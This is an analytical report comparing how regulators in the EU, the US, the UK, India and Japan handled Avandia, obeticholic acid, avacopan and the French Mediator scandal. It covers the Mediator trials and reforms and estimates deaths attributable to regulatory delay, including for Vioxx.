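The FDA and the EMA started from different positions on Avandia. The FDA approved it in 1999 as a first treatment that could be taken alone. The EMA had similar data but rejected that use, and in 2000 it accepted the drug only as an addition to older ones. It also ruled Avandia out for patients with heart failure and for those on insulin. The FDA was stricter about insulin in 2007, when it advised against combining it with Avandia while the EMA dropped its own ban on the combination.

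### The EMA's defence of the ten years

When reporters asked why the suspension had taken ten years, Eichler said that heart attacks are very common in people with diabetes, so it is hard to tell whether the drug or the disease caused them. He said that nearly every drug produces early signals, and that if regulators acted on all of them, "we'd probably not have a single drug for our patients on the market". He added that the agency was not happy about the delay.

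When the EMA approved Avandia, it asked for the RECORD trial to find out whether the drug was safe for the heart. The final results reached the agency in September 2009, but the trial's open-label design made them inconclusive. Pouwels and van Grootheest therefore recommended that regulators examine the plans for safety trials more closely before the trials begin. The FDA was slower than the EMA, taking about eight years to require a heart safety trial of its own.

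The EMA's timing in 2010 is harder to defend on the evidence. In March, when its committee already had the RECORD results, it judged that Avandia's benefits still outweighed its risks and recommended renewing the authorisation for five years. Six months later it reversed its position, citing new studies. But Nissen's updated estimate of heart attack risk was lower than his first, and Graham's Medicare study found no significant increase in heart attacks. An FDA meta-analysis of 52 short trials did give an odds ratio of 1.80 for heart attacks (confidence interval 1.03 to 3.25), but this was based on few events.

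Pouwels and van Grootheest suggest that the difference between 2007 and 2010 was the chance of getting a better answer. In 2007 both agencies could wait for RECORD. By July 2010 RECORD had ended, and the FDA had halted enrolment in its successor, TIDE, at 1,332 of a planned 16,000 patients. The EMA's committee then doubted that TIDE would ever provide the expected information. By halting enrolment, the FDA had made it harder for the EMA to keep waiting.

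### Obeticholic acid in Europe, the United States and India

Obeticholic acid (brand name Ocaliva) treats primary biliary cholangitis, a rare disease that slowly destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. American and EU regulators approved it in 2016 on early evidence, provided that further research confirmed the benefit. The later trial, COBALT (747-302), did not show that fewer patients got worse or died on the drug than on placebo.

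On 28 June 2024 the EMA recommended revoking Ocaliva's authorisation, after hearing from liver specialists and patients (EMA, 2024). It judged that studies of patients in ordinary practice could not outweigh the failed trial. The European Commission made the recommendation binding on 30 August (EMA, *Ocaliva*). Advanz Pharma, which sold the drug in Europe, went to court and won a temporary suspension of the decision on 5 September. The revocation took effect in late November (Moran, 2024, *PBC therapy Ocaliva gets conditional nod revoked in Europe*).

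Advanz said the revocation of Ocaliva's European approval was not based on safety concerns, ConsultantLive reported. This is a weak objection, because even a modest risk is hard to justify without a confirmed benefit. The company also said thousands of patients would lose out, but Barrie (2024) reports in *Ocaliva approval in Europe withdrawn following data re-assessment* that existing patients could still get the drug through special access programmes.

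In the United States, an advisory committee voted 10 to 1 against the drug, and in November 2024 the FDA refused to give it full approval (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). The drug stayed on sale, however, under its original accelerated approval. The next month the FDA reported serious liver injuries in patients without cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). Among lower-risk patients in the trial, seven of 81 on the drug needed a liver transplant, compared with one of 68 on placebo, according to Tablets & Capsules' *Intercept Pulls Liver Disease Drug from U.S. Market*. The relative risk is 5.9, but a rough confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 47, so the transplants alone are weak evidence of harm. The FDA also found a higher risk of death on the drug.

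In September 2025 the FDA asked the American seller, Intercept, to withdraw obeticholic acid and put its trials on hold. Fierce Pharma's *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US* reported that Intercept complied but disagreed about the balance of benefits and risks.

India, which had approved the drug in March 2020, acted only after the American withdrawal. Mint reported that the Indian regulator ordered a recall and an immediate halt to manufacture and sale, pending a fresh safety review. Uday Bhaskar, a former head of India's pharmaceutical export council, asked why the regulator's expert committee had not acted for more than a year after foreign regulators had stopped the drug. He said that ten or eleven manufacturers had kept making the drug or its active ingredient, and he doubted that the recall would work nationwide.

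The objection is persuasive because the Indian order relied on foreign findings, and its explanation of why the benefit was unproven repeated the EMA's conclusions almost word for word. India's experts may have had good reasons to check those conclusions, but none of the reasons Mint quoted should have required more than a year of checking.

### Avacopan outside the United States

In August 2026 the EU revoked its authorisation of avacopan over "serious breaches" in the conduct of the main trial, according to BioSpace. The New England Journal of Medicine had retracted the trial's paper in June at the request of two authors. They had not known that ChemoCentryx, after seeing the results, had nine patients reassessed.

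The MHRA followed in September with a slower withdrawal. New British patients can no longer start the drug, but existing patients can stay on it while their doctors move them to other treatments. The authorisation is due to end on 1 March 2027. The six-month transition makes sense because a relapse of the disease can destroy a kidney. Amgen objected that the MHRA had not properly recognised the rest of the evidence.

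Japan instead told the local seller, Kissei, to add warnings about liver complications and deaths. This is a surprisingly mild response from the country where most of the worst liver injuries occurred. The warnings may help doctors catch those injuries early, but they don't address the doubt about whether avacopan works.

### Testing the explanations

| Place | Obeticholic acid | Avacopan |
|---|---|---|
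| EU | Revocation in force from late November 2024 | Revocation in August 2026 |
| UK | No immediate change after the EMA's 2024 recommendation | No new patients from September 2026; exit by 1 March 2027 |
| US | FDA request in September 2025; company agreed | FDA request in January 2026; company refused; still on sale in early September 2026 |
| India | Halt and recall after the American withdrawal | – |
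| Japan | – | New warnings in 2026 |

Differences in law explain much of the split over avacopan. EU authorities could revoke the drug's authorization because its benefits no longer clearly outweighed its risks, while the FDA must establish a specific ground for withdrawal and offer Amgen a hearing. But European law can also cause delay. Advanz used it to keep obeticholic acid on the market for almost three more months.

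The company's willingness to withdraw its drug made a larger difference in the United States. Within about four months, the FDA asked Intercept and Amgen each to withdraw a drug. Intercept agreed, but Amgen refused. Their legal positions probably influenced their answers. Intercept's trial had failed, and its drug had only accelerated approval, which the FDA can now withdraw through a simpler procedure. Amgen's drug had ordinary approval, and the company could argue that its trial had succeeded. In India, several companies sold generic versions of Intercept's drug, obeticholic acid, so the regulator could not rely on one company's consent.

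The availability of other treatments is a limited explanation for why regulators decide differently. Pioglitazone was on sale on both sides of the Atlantic when the agencies split over Avandia. The EU revoked approval of obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) when it was the only approved second-line treatment there, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Ocaliva loses EU approval as Intercept awaits FDA decision* (2024). The United States kept the drug until September 2025, by which time patients had new drugs from Ipsen and Gilead, as MedCity News noted. If alternatives explained the difference, the United States would have acted first. The EMA's decision still makes sense, because patients lose little when a regulator removes a drug that does not work, even if they have nothing else to take.

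Regulators' attitudes to uncertainty affect their decisions, but neither the FDA nor the EMA is consistently more cautious. The FDA left obeticholic acid on sale after its confirmatory trial failed, whereas the EMA treated that failure as decisive. In 2007, the FDA was more cautious than the EMA about combining Avandia with insulin. Experts within one agency can disagree just as widely, as two FDA offices did over Avandia when they had the same data and worked under the same law.

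Access to data probably affects when agencies act more than which measure they choose. The EMA had accepted the RECORD trial based largely on the company's summaries, while an FDA reviewer read hundreds of case files. Once the FDA published its analyses in July 2010, the EMA used them and acted quickly, but the agencies still chose different measures.

Relying on another agency's review can save work but does not guarantee a faster decision, as India's case showed. One regulator's decision also does not bind those in neighbouring countries. After the EMA's recommendation on obeticholic acid, the British Society of Gastroenterology reminded doctors that it did not apply in the UK (BSG's *European Medicines Association (EMA) statement on Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva)*).

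### What patients gain and lose when regulators disagree

Suppose three regulators each have an 80% chance of judging a drug correctly. If two of them copy the first, there is a 20% chance that all three remove a safe drug. If they judge independently, that chance falls below 1%, but the chance that at least one leaves a dangerous drug on sale rises from 20% to 49%. On average, the same number of countries make the wrong decision either way. Independent judgement has the advantage that a disagreement gives each regulator a reason to check its own decision.

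Regulators often depend on the same company's trials, so their judgments are not fully independent of one another. The first public sign of trouble with avacopan's main trial came from a shareholders' lawsuit rather than a second agency's review.

The FDA restricted Avandia while the EMA suspended it, and the case shows that a milder measure can be easier to correct. The FDA ordered a new review of the RECORD trial and lifted its main restrictions in 2013 after seeing the results. The EMA would end its suspension only if new evidence identified a group of patients who should take the drug, and the review did not identify one. Lifting the US restrictions helped few patients because doctors had already stopped prescribing the drug.

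When regulators decide differently, researchers can also compare countries that keep a drug with countries that remove it. This would have been little help with Avandia. In Australia, where the drug stayed on sale, use had fallen below 0.15 daily doses per 1,000 people by July 2011, according to Niyomnaitham and colleagues. That is enough for at most about 3,400 people, far too few to detect a moderate rise in heart attacks. Avacopan may be more informative, because British patients will have to switch while Americans can stay on it. Researchers could compare relapses and liver injuries, though differences in care between the two countries would make the results less certain.

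If the harm is real, disagreement between regulators hurts patients in the slower country. If a country with a million users of the invented painkiller removed it a year after its neighbour, those users would have 5,000 extra heart attacks during that year. French patients were in this position with Mediator, whose active ingredient had left the Spanish and Italian markets years before France suspended it.

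A regulator that needs time to check a foreign decision can stop new prescriptions in the meantime. If India had done this with obeticholic acid in the summer of 2024, existing patients could have stayed on the drug under supervision, and no new patients would have started a treatment whose main trial had failed.

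## The Mediator case in France and the reform that followed

Servier sold Mediator (benfluorex) in France for 33 years, officially to support dieting in people with diabetes or high blood fats. The French drug agency already knew of its dangers. By 1997 it had suspended two closely related Servier drugs, which could damage the heart valves and the arteries of the lungs, and its reviewers had long doubted that Mediator did much for diabetes. Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011), in *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®*, reconstructed the delay for IGAS, the French government's inspectorate for health and social affairs.

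### Three drugs with the same breakdown product

In the 1960s Servier's chemists looked for drugs that would suppress appetite as amphetamine does, but without its stimulant effects. They developed fenfluramine and benfluorex from norfenfluramine, a slightly modified amphetamine. Servier sold fenfluramine as Ponderal from 1963 and later added dexfenfluramine (Isomeride), one of fenfluramine's two mirror-image forms.

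The body turns all three drugs into norfenfluramine. At the recommended doses, each produces about 50 nanograms of it per millilitre of blood. Benfluorex itself disappears from the blood almost at once, so Bensadon and colleagues concluded that patients prescribed Mediator had in effect been taking norfenfluramine.

Fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine can leave plaques on the heart valves, which then leak. *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use* (Dahl, Allen and colleagues, 2008) reports on 5,743 users examined at one American clinic. About 20% of the women and 12% of the men had at least a mild leak of the aortic valve or a moderate leak of the mitral valve, and leaks were more common after longer use.

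In a 1970 scientific collection, Servier's researchers called Mediator's active compound, benfluorex, "clearly a potent anorexic" in one article and suggested in another that it might change how the body handles fats and sugars. Servier based its marketing on this possible metabolic effect rather than on appetite suppression. It also tried unsuccessfully to change the name benfluorex, because the World Health Organization uses the ending "-orex" for appetite suppressants.

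### Doubts about the benefit

The French authorities repeatedly decided to narrow Mediator's approved uses, but the decisions had little effect.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1987 | Keep the use for high blood fats and drop diabetes | Not applied, because a later review was to consider diabetes again |
| March 1995 | Drop diabetes, since the trials had no control groups | The agency left the authorisation unchanged |
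| April 1997 | Remove diabetes from the authorisation | The agency reversed this in June 1997 |
| April 2000 | Refuse Servier's request to make Mediator a main diabetes drug | In June 2001 the agency accepted the original, minor use in diabetes |
| July 2007 | Remove high blood fats and keep diabetes | The agency did not notify doctors, and use outside the approved purposes rose from about 20% to about 70% |

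Bensadon and colleagues found that the agency kept postponing its decisions because Servier promised new studies, although the reviewers knew the weaknesses of such studies. Off-label use rose after 2007, presumably in part because patients taking Mediator for high blood fats now counted as off-label users.

A separate committee, which advises on what public health insurance should cover, rated Mediator's medical value as insufficient in November 1999. Successive governments removed drugs with this rating from coverage in stages, and Mediator was in the last group. When that group came up in 2006, the committee postponed its opinion on Mediator's use in diabetes because the agency was reassessing that use. In 2007 the agency kept diabetes as an approved use, and public insurance continued to pay for the drug.

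### Warnings from 1995 to 2007

In March 1995 the confidential results of an international study launched by Servier showed that appetite suppressants could cause pulmonary arterial hypertension. The agency restricted them to obese patients for at most three months. It left out Mediator, which its evaluation department did not regard as an appetite suppressant. The health ministry did regard benfluorex, Mediator's active ingredient, as one, and banned pharmacists from using it in medicines they mixed themselves, but they could still sell Mediator.

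The agency's safety monitoring staff suspected the connection with fenfluramine and opened an unofficial inquiry into Mediator that May. A technical committee met 17 times over the next ten years, but the national drug safety commission did not formally put the drug on its agenda until November 2005.

The best chance to act came in 1999. On 10 February a doctor reported the Marseille case, a patient with a diseased aortic valve, and in June another report described pulmonary arterial hypertension. The monitoring unit wrote to the head of drug evaluation that month, linking both illnesses to the fenfluramines and asking for a faster review. Bensadon and colleagues found no reply to the letter.

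The national commission discussed Mediator on 7 July only under other business, and the meeting papers omitted the valve case, although a note for another committee the next day mentioned it. The monitoring unit downgraded the drug's role in the case to "doubtful" without consulting the technical committee or asking Marseille for the patient's documents. The commission therefore never properly considered this case, which should have alarmed it more than any other.

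Three senior doctors at the national health insurer also wrote to the agency about Mediator's misuse as a slimming drug, but their warning never reached the safety committees. According to TRT World's *French drug company accused of favouring profits over lives*, a doctor who had raised concerns in 1998 later testified that he was bullied into retracting them.

Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that Italy's agency questioned the drug's safety at European level in 1998. The Italian agency supplied detailed reports on the toxicity of norfenfluramine, but the European discussions stalled. In February 2001 Servier sent the French agency a plan for a year-long trial with ultrasound scans of patients' hearts. Bensadon and colleagues found no sign that the company ever ran the trial.

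On 3 October 2003, Spain told the EMA about a patient with valve disease. Servier then asked to withdraw the drug in Spain, and did the same in Italy. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* dates the Italian withdrawal to 2004 and the Spanish one to 2005, though TRT World reports that Servier had withdrawn the drug from both countries by 2004. Because the company requested the withdrawals, they could look like commercial decisions, which may have made them easier for other regulators to ignore. The French safety committees did not receive the Spanish warning in full.

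In January 2006, France's national audit office criticised the agency for saying nothing when Mediator left the Spanish market, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The agency's director general wrongly replied in April that Mediator was no longer on sale. Bensadon and colleagues thought that none of the agency's heads had received accurate information about the drug, and that ministers had not heard about its risks until its suspension was imminent.

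In March 2007 the national commission asked for a full reassessment, and some members already thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but the committee responsible for marketing authorisations did not propose withdrawal. As at the FDA, the experts who studied harms had less say than those who had approved the drug.

### Frachon's study and the suspension

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at Brest University Hospital, began investigating Mediator after treating an obese patient in 2007 who later died. She and her colleagues first described five patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension and one with severe valve disease, all of whom had taken the drug. They then ran a case-control study.

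Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010), in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, searched the hospital's records for patients with a leaking mitral valve between January 2003 and June 2009. They found 682, of whom 636 had a known cause, such as an infection or a weakened heart muscle, and 27 had none. They matched each of these 27 cases with two patients of the same sex and similar age whose leak had a known cause. Interviewers who did not know which group a patient was in then asked patients and their family doctors about past use of Mediator and similar drugs.

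Nineteen of the 27 cases had taken Mediator, compared with three of the 54 controls. The odds ratio was 40.4 (confidence interval 9.7 to 168.3). The cases were also heavier, more often had diabetes and had more often taken dexfenfluramine. Adjusting for these differences reduced the odds ratio to 17.1 (3.5 to 83).

The study was small and came from a single hospital, so the size of the effect was very uncertain. But even the lower end of the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio was far above the odds ratio of 1.43 that had started the dispute over Avandia. All three controls who had taken Mediator started it after their diagnosis, so the drug could not have caused their valve leaks. The main limitation is that the odds ratio does not measure how many of Mediator's users fell ill.

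A randomised trial that Servier submitted in 2009 also linked Mediator to valve leakage. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* reports 82 cases of new or increased leakage on Mediator and 33 on pioglitazone, an odds ratio of 2.97 (1.91 to 4.63). Most leaks were mild and none caused symptoms. Random assignment largely rules out confounding as the reason for the difference. Mediator also lowered blood sugar less than pioglitazone did.

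Servier proposed that only specialists should prescribe the drug and that patients should have regular heart scans. In July 2009 the national commission still wanted to wait for further studies, one of which would take at least another year. It changed its mind on 29 September and called the signal unacceptable. In October the national health insurer sent the agency a preliminary analysis that also found very high relative risks. The suspension took effect on 30 November, ten years and nine months after the Marseille report. About 300,000 French patients had been taking Mediator each year.

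### The inspectors' verdict and Servier's defence

Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999. They mainly blamed Servier, which had lobbied officials and experts for 35 years to keep the drug on sale. They also found that the agency was slow, overworked and afraid of lawsuits, and that when the evidence was uncertain, it favored the drug over patients' safety. Representatives of the pharmaceutical industry's trade association sat on the agency's committees, and at least two senior officials formed financial ties with Servier after leaving the agency.

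The inspectors had only six weeks and no legal power to inspect Servier, so they relied on public documents, the company's letters to officials and about a hundred interviews. Their account of the agency is therefore better supported than their account of what Servier's managers knew.

At the trial, Servier's lawyers said the company had been unaware of the risks before 2009 and had never presented Mediator as a diet pill. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Servier's representative, Emmanuel Canet, admitted that the company had given too little information about the risk and had been wrong not to run case-control studies. But he said there had been too few known cases, and that what seemed obvious now had not been obvious then.

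Canet's point about hindsight would be stronger for an unfamiliar drug, since most first case reports are never confirmed. But doctors were linking Mediator to the same two illnesses that had led to the withdrawal of other drugs with the same breakdown product, and Italy's agency was making that argument at the time. Mediator had so little benefit that even a modest probability of harm justified removing it.

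The shortage of reported cases did not justify delaying a study either. Frachon found her cases in hospital records, which could be searched even if no doctor had suspected Mediator. Research on fenfluramine had also moved much faster, with three controlled studies appearing within about a year of a 1997 report on 24 American women with valve disease.

The agency's lawyers accepted some responsibility but said that Servier had misled it. There is evidence for this, since in 1999 the company removed a sentence from a document for the agency in which it had acknowledged that benfluorex was only a precursor of other substances. But the agency's monitoring unit made the connection with fenfluramine that year, so the missing sentence does not explain why the unit's warning went unanswered.

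### The law of 29 December 2011

The inspectors warned in their first report against drawing general conclusions from one drug. Five months later, *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011) concluded that the case did reveal wider failings. A parliamentary inquiry adopted its report in June 2011, with one abstention, according to the Assemblée nationale. The reform became law on 29 December.

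The law replaced Afssaps with a new agency, ANSM, which took over in May 2012. It also required officials and outside experts to declare their interests publicly, and companies to disclose their agreements with health professionals and any benefits given to them. Disclosure makes it easier to notice that an adviser works for the company under review, but only if someone enforces the rules. France had had rules on declaring interests since 1993, and experts did not always follow them. A declaration made in office also cannot cover a job that the official takes later.

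ANSM can require companies to study a drug's safety and effectiveness after approval. That power might have forced Servier to run the heart trial it proposed in 2001. But Mediator stayed on sale partly because the agency kept waiting for one more study. Requiring another study could therefore prolong a delay unless the agency sets a deadline and decides what it will do if the company misses it.

The law also tightened the rules on off-label prescribing. In general, a doctor may prescribe a drug outside its approved uses only if no suitable approved treatment is available. The doctor must also tell the patient that the use is off-label and note this on the prescription. ANSM can issue temporary recommendations for such uses and have patients monitored. These rules could have exposed Mediator's use for slimming if doctors had recorded it honestly.

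It is hard to tell whether the law has shortened lags. Withdrawals are rare, and the Oxford reviews include too few years after the reform to show a change. New European rules on drug safety also took effect in 2012, so any improvement since then may not be due to the French law. A law also cannot ensure that a warning like the monitoring unit's note of June 1999 gets an answer, because that depends on experts who understand its importance and managers who respond.

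### The criminal trials

In August 2017 investigating magistrates sent 14 people and 11 organisations for trial, including the agency and ten Servier companies. The Paris criminal court gave its judgment on 29 March 2021. Prosecutors, six Servier companies and several victims appealed, and the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) ruled on 20 December 2023 after 99 days of hearings.

| Charge against Servier | Criminal court, 2021 | Appeal court, 2023 |
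|---|---|---|
| Aggravated deception | Guilty | Guilty |
| Manslaughter and unintentional injury | Guilty | Guilty |
| Obtaining marketing authorisations by fraud | Too late to prosecute | Guilty |
| Defrauding health insurers | Not proven | Guilty |

Neither court found that Servier had deliberately breached a specific safety duty, which would have made the manslaughter offence more serious.

In 2021, the court also convicted the agency of manslaughter and unintentional injury through negligence and fined it €303,000, Prescrire's *France's Mediator° trial* reported. The agency did not appeal.

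The appeal judges held that Mediator's effect on appetite was weak but beyond dispute, and that Servier had knowingly hidden it since before the drug went on sale. Bensadon and colleagues had called the effect powerful, mainly on the basis of animal studies. The fraud charges, however, depended on the concealment, which allowed Servier to register Mediator as a metabolic drug and have public insurance pay for it on that basis.

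The court also ruled that Servier should have warned the agency, doctors and patients about pulmonary arterial hypertension from 1995 and about valve disease from 1997, and should have recommended limits on the drug's use. Measured from those dates, patients went without a warning about pulmonary hypertension for 14 years and about valve disease for 12. The inspectors' date of 1999 is later because they were judging when the agency should have removed the drug. In a separate civil case, France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, held that a seriously documented suspicion was enough to oblige Servier to inform patients and doctors, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

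The appeal court fined the six companies €9.2 million in total. Jean-Philippe Seta, Servier's former operational president, received a four-year sentence, with three years suspended and one to be served at home with an electronic tag. The court cleared him of defrauding the insurers. Prescrire's *Procès Mediator° en appel* pointed out that all the prison sentences given in 2021 had been fully suspended.

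The largest sum was the €415.6 million the companies had to pay health insurers for their financial losses, about 45 times the fines. Patients have pursued compensation separately through the civil courts and a national compensation office. By 31 July 2026, courts or their experts had examined 993 civil claims and attributed the illness to Mediator in 263 of them, according to Servier (2026). The compensation office had received another 10,241 claims.

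## Estimating the deaths and injuries caused by delay

Researchers use the number of users and the increase in risk to estimate how many people a drug has killed. Compensation claims are a poor guide because many victims never file one, and experts often cannot tell whether a particular patient would have fallen ill anyway. Researchers' estimates for a single drug can differ threefold, and most cover all use since launch, not just the use that earlier action would have prevented.

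### The basic calculation

An estimate needs the amount of use in person-years, the rate of the illness without the drug ($I_0$) and the relative risk (RR):

$$\text{excess events}=\text{person-years}\times I_0\times(\mathrm{RR}-1)$$

For the invented painkiller's million users, this gives 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 5,000, extra heart attacks a year.

The toll of delay is smaller. It includes only use after the date when the regulator or company should have acted, and it subtracts the harm that patients' next treatment would have done:

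$$\text{toll of delay}=\text{person-years after that date}\times I_0\times(\mathrm{RR}_{\text{drug}}-\mathrm{RR}_{\text{replacement}})$$

Suppose the painkiller stays on sale for five years, but the evidence justified removing it after two. It causes 25,000 heart attacks, 15,000 of them in the last three years. If everyone would have switched to a painkiller with a relative risk of 1.2, the delay caused 9,000 of those 15,000. Patients who would have stopped treatment altogether would have had a relative risk of 1 instead.

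### Rebuilding the Vioxx estimate

David Graham and colleagues published the best-known Vioxx estimate in the Lancet in January 2005. They calculated that the drug had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They counted sudden cardiac deaths and heart attacks that required hospital admission.

The estimate is based on 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, 17.6% of them for a high dose. It uses relative risks from two Merck trials, 5 for the high dose and 2 for the standard dose, and baseline rates of 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years from the control groups of earlier painkiller studies. If each prescription lasted about 25 days, these inputs almost exactly reproduce the published range.

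| | High dose | Standard dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 1.3 million | 6.0 million | 7.3 million |
| Extra cases at 7.9 per 1,000 | 40,600 | 47,600 | 88,200 |
| Extra cases at 12.4 per 1,000 | 63,800 | 74,700 | 138,500 |

Nearly half of the extra cases come from the high dose, so the total depends heavily on the relative risk of 5 used for that dose. That figure came from VIGOR, which had only 24 heart attacks and compared Vioxx with naproxen. Multiplying a baseline of 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year by 5 implies about 32 extra heart attacks a year for every 1,000 high-dose users, whereas the difference in VIGOR was about five. Ordinary users probably did face a larger increase, because VIGOR excluded people who had recently had a heart attack, but an increase six times as large is a strong assumption.

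Graham's team had also measured the risk itself, in the Kaiser Permanente study he had described to the Senate. Compared with Celebrex users, patients on Vioxx had 3.58 times the odds of serious heart disease at the high dose and 1.47 times at the standard dose. Compared with people whose last painkiller prescription had run out more than 60 days earlier, their odds were 3.00 and 1.23 times as high. The high-dose results were based on only ten cases. The whole group of painkiller users had 8,143 cases in 2.3 million person-years, or 3.5 per 1,000 person-years.

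| Relative risks, high and standard dose | Baseline 3.5 per 1,000 | Baseline 7.9 | Baseline 12.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 (Merck's trials) | 39,000 | 88,000 | 138,000 |
| 3.58 and 1.47 (against Celebrex) | 22,000 | 49,000 | 76,000 |
| 3.00 and 1.23 (against people no longer taking painkillers) | 14,000 | 31,000 | 49,000 |

The lowest baseline is probably too low for Vioxx, because most people in the Kaiser group took ibuprofen or naproxen, and the Vioxx users tended to be older. The middle baseline gives a total of about 30,000 to 90,000, which seems easier to defend than the published range. The true total could still be lower or higher, since the confidence interval for the standard dose in the last row (0.89 to 1.71) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

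All these totals also treat every month on Vioxx as equally dangerous. If the risk began only after 18 months, as the APPROVe trial seemed to suggest, the totals should exclude anyone who stopped sooner. Graham and colleagues thought APPROVe had too few early events to show a difference. In their own data, patients had taken Vioxx for an average of about 113 days before their heart attack or death. That is weak evidence of an early risk, because most users may have taken the drug only briefly. Wayne Ray, one of the team, had consulted for Pfizer, which made Celebrex, and for plaintiffs' lawyers.

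Newspapers and lawyers can easily convert the number of cases into a number of deaths. Graham and colleagues gave no total for deaths, but they cited a national estimate that 44% of such cases are fatal, which would mean 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. In the Kaiser group, only 27% of the cases were fatal, which would reduce the range to 24,000 to 38,000.

### The part due to delay

We can estimate how many of the Vioxx cases were due to delay by assuming steady use from the end of May 1999 to the end of September 2004. This gives about 20 million prescriptions a year, close to the 19 million that pharmacies dispensed in 2000. The start dates below are those used earlier to measure Vioxx's lag.

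| Count use after the end of | Share of all use | Extra cases, Merck's trials | Extra cases, against Celebrex |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 (launch) | 100% | 88,000–140,000 | 49,000–76,000 |
| June 2000 | 80% | 70,000–112,000 | 39,000–61,000 |
| December 2000 | 70% | 62,000–98,000 | 34,000–54,000 |
| June 2001 | 61% | 54,000–85,000 | 30,000–46,000 |
| April 2002 | 45% | 40,000–63,000 | 22,000–35,000 |

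The last column assumes that every patient would have switched to Celebrex. But Celebrex looked unusually safe in the Kaiser data, with a relative risk of 0.84, and a later trial found that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. If patients had instead switched to naproxen, which had a relative risk of 1.14 in the same study, the toll from the end of 2000 would be 16,000 to 26,000. At VIGOR's rates, which may not apply to most users, that switch would also have caused about 120,000 more ulcers, bleeds and similar events. A complete estimate has to include these events, although an ulcer is usually less serious than a heart attack.

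### Why the Mediator estimates differ

The estimates for Mediator all use French health insurance records. Afssaps' *Médiator® (chlorhydrate de benfluorex)* (2010) describes a study of 303,000 people who took the drug in 2006. Over the next four years, hospitals admitted 597 of them with leaking or diseased heart valves. Sixty-four of these patients died, about 46 of them because of valve disease. Patients had taken Mediator for 2.8 years on average, and total use from 1979 to 2009 came to 7 million person-years. From these figures, the agency's experts estimated that the drug had caused nearly 500 deaths.

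One of those experts, Catherine Hill, a biostatistician at the Gustave-Roussy cancer institute, told the national drug safety commission that Mediator had caused 465 deaths, 3,500 hospital admissions and 1,750 heart operations, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Etudes et controverses*. A rough calculation gives about the same number of deaths. The study covered about 850,000 person-years of use, so 46 deaths scale up to about 380, and extending the follow-up from 4.5 years to Hill's 5.5 brings the total to 465. This calculation attributes every valve death to the drug, but if Mediator tripled the risk, about a third of those patients would have had valve disease anyway.

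In 2012 Agnès Fournier and Mahmoud Zureik, who had also advised Afssaps, estimated about 3,100 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths. This was slightly fewer admissions than Hill had estimated, but almost three times as many deaths. In *Letter to the Editor*, Deltour, Coste and Tupinon-Mathieu (2012) set out the main steps of the calculation to criticise them. All three worked for Servier, but following those steps does give the published figures.

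Fournier and Zureik assumed that the danger began after a patient had taken 30 boxes. About 78 million of the 145 million boxes sold went to patients past that point, compared with 10 million taken by the patients in the insurance study. They scaled up the 597 admissions accordingly, to 4,531. With a relative risk of 3.1, Mediator caused (3.1 − 1)/3.1, or 68%, of these, or about 3,100. They multiplied that number by 43% to estimate the deaths.

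The 43% came from a North American study in which people with moderate or severe valve disease died at 1.75 times the usual rate. The disease therefore accounted for 0.75/1.75 of their deaths. Applying that share to every patient admitted to hospital in effect counts deaths over the rest of their lives, whereas Hill stopped counting after five and a half years. Deltour and colleagues proposed two lower figures.

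| Share of admitted patients whom valve disease kills | Source of the share | Deaths among 3,100 admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | North Americans with moderate or severe valve disease | about 1,300 |
| 26% | Pooled population studies, including milder disease | about 800 |
| 7.7% | The 46 deaths among 597 French patients | about 240 |

The lowest figure is too low for a lifetime toll, because some patients entered hospital shortly before the study ended and any later deaths were not counted. The 43% may be too high, because half of the French patients had valve surgery and their outlook may differ from that of the North Americans. Servier's employees objected more convincingly that the relative risk came from diabetics aged 40 to 69 and might not apply to everyone who took Mediator over three decades.

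*Benfluorex and Mortality* (2013) rejected both death estimates as "unsafe" and said there were no data to calculate the risk of death. This is too strict, because French patients did die of valve disease after taking a drug that raised the risk of it, but it is a fair warning against treating 500 or 1,300 deaths as a measurement. The totals also leave out deaths from pulmonary arterial hypertension, which the agency could not yet count reliably.

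Experts appointed by the investigating magistrates adopted the higher estimate and put long-term deaths at 1,300 to 1,800, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator le rapport d'expertise judiciaire suit l'INSERM*. By 2014 a member of parliament had cited a possible toll of more than 2,000 in the Assemblée nationale written question *Médiator*.

These totals cover Mediator's whole time on the market, so only part of them can be attributed to delay. If use was steady from 1979 to 2009, about 35% of it came after the Marseille report of February 1999. Suspending sales at that point would then have prevented roughly 160 of the deaths in Hill's estimate, or 450 of those in Fournier and Zureik's. The magistrates' experts thought that Servier or the authorities should have suspended sales between 1998 and 2003. Counting the delay from the end of 2003 would roughly halve these figures. Little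 needs to be subtracted for the harms of a replacement drug, because Mediator did so little for patients that there was little to replace.

Hill (2011), in *Mortalité attribuable au benfluorex (Mediator®)*, explains why such totals cannot settle individual claims. Doctors can only judge how plausible it is that the drug caused a particular patient's illness, while researchers can estimate how many deaths it caused across a population without knowing which ones.

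### Avandia when the relative risk is near 1

In June 2010 Graham said that Avandia might have caused as many as 100,000 heart attacks, strokes, deaths and cases of heart failure since 1999 (*Study Ties Avandia to Heart Attack and Stroke*, Drug Discovery and Development, 2010). According to *Draft study links Avandia to thousands of heart attacks strokes*, a draft of his Medicare study had put the number among Medicare patients at up to 48,000. The draft described these events as avoidable if the patients had taken a different drug, so it allowed for a replacement, pioglitazone.

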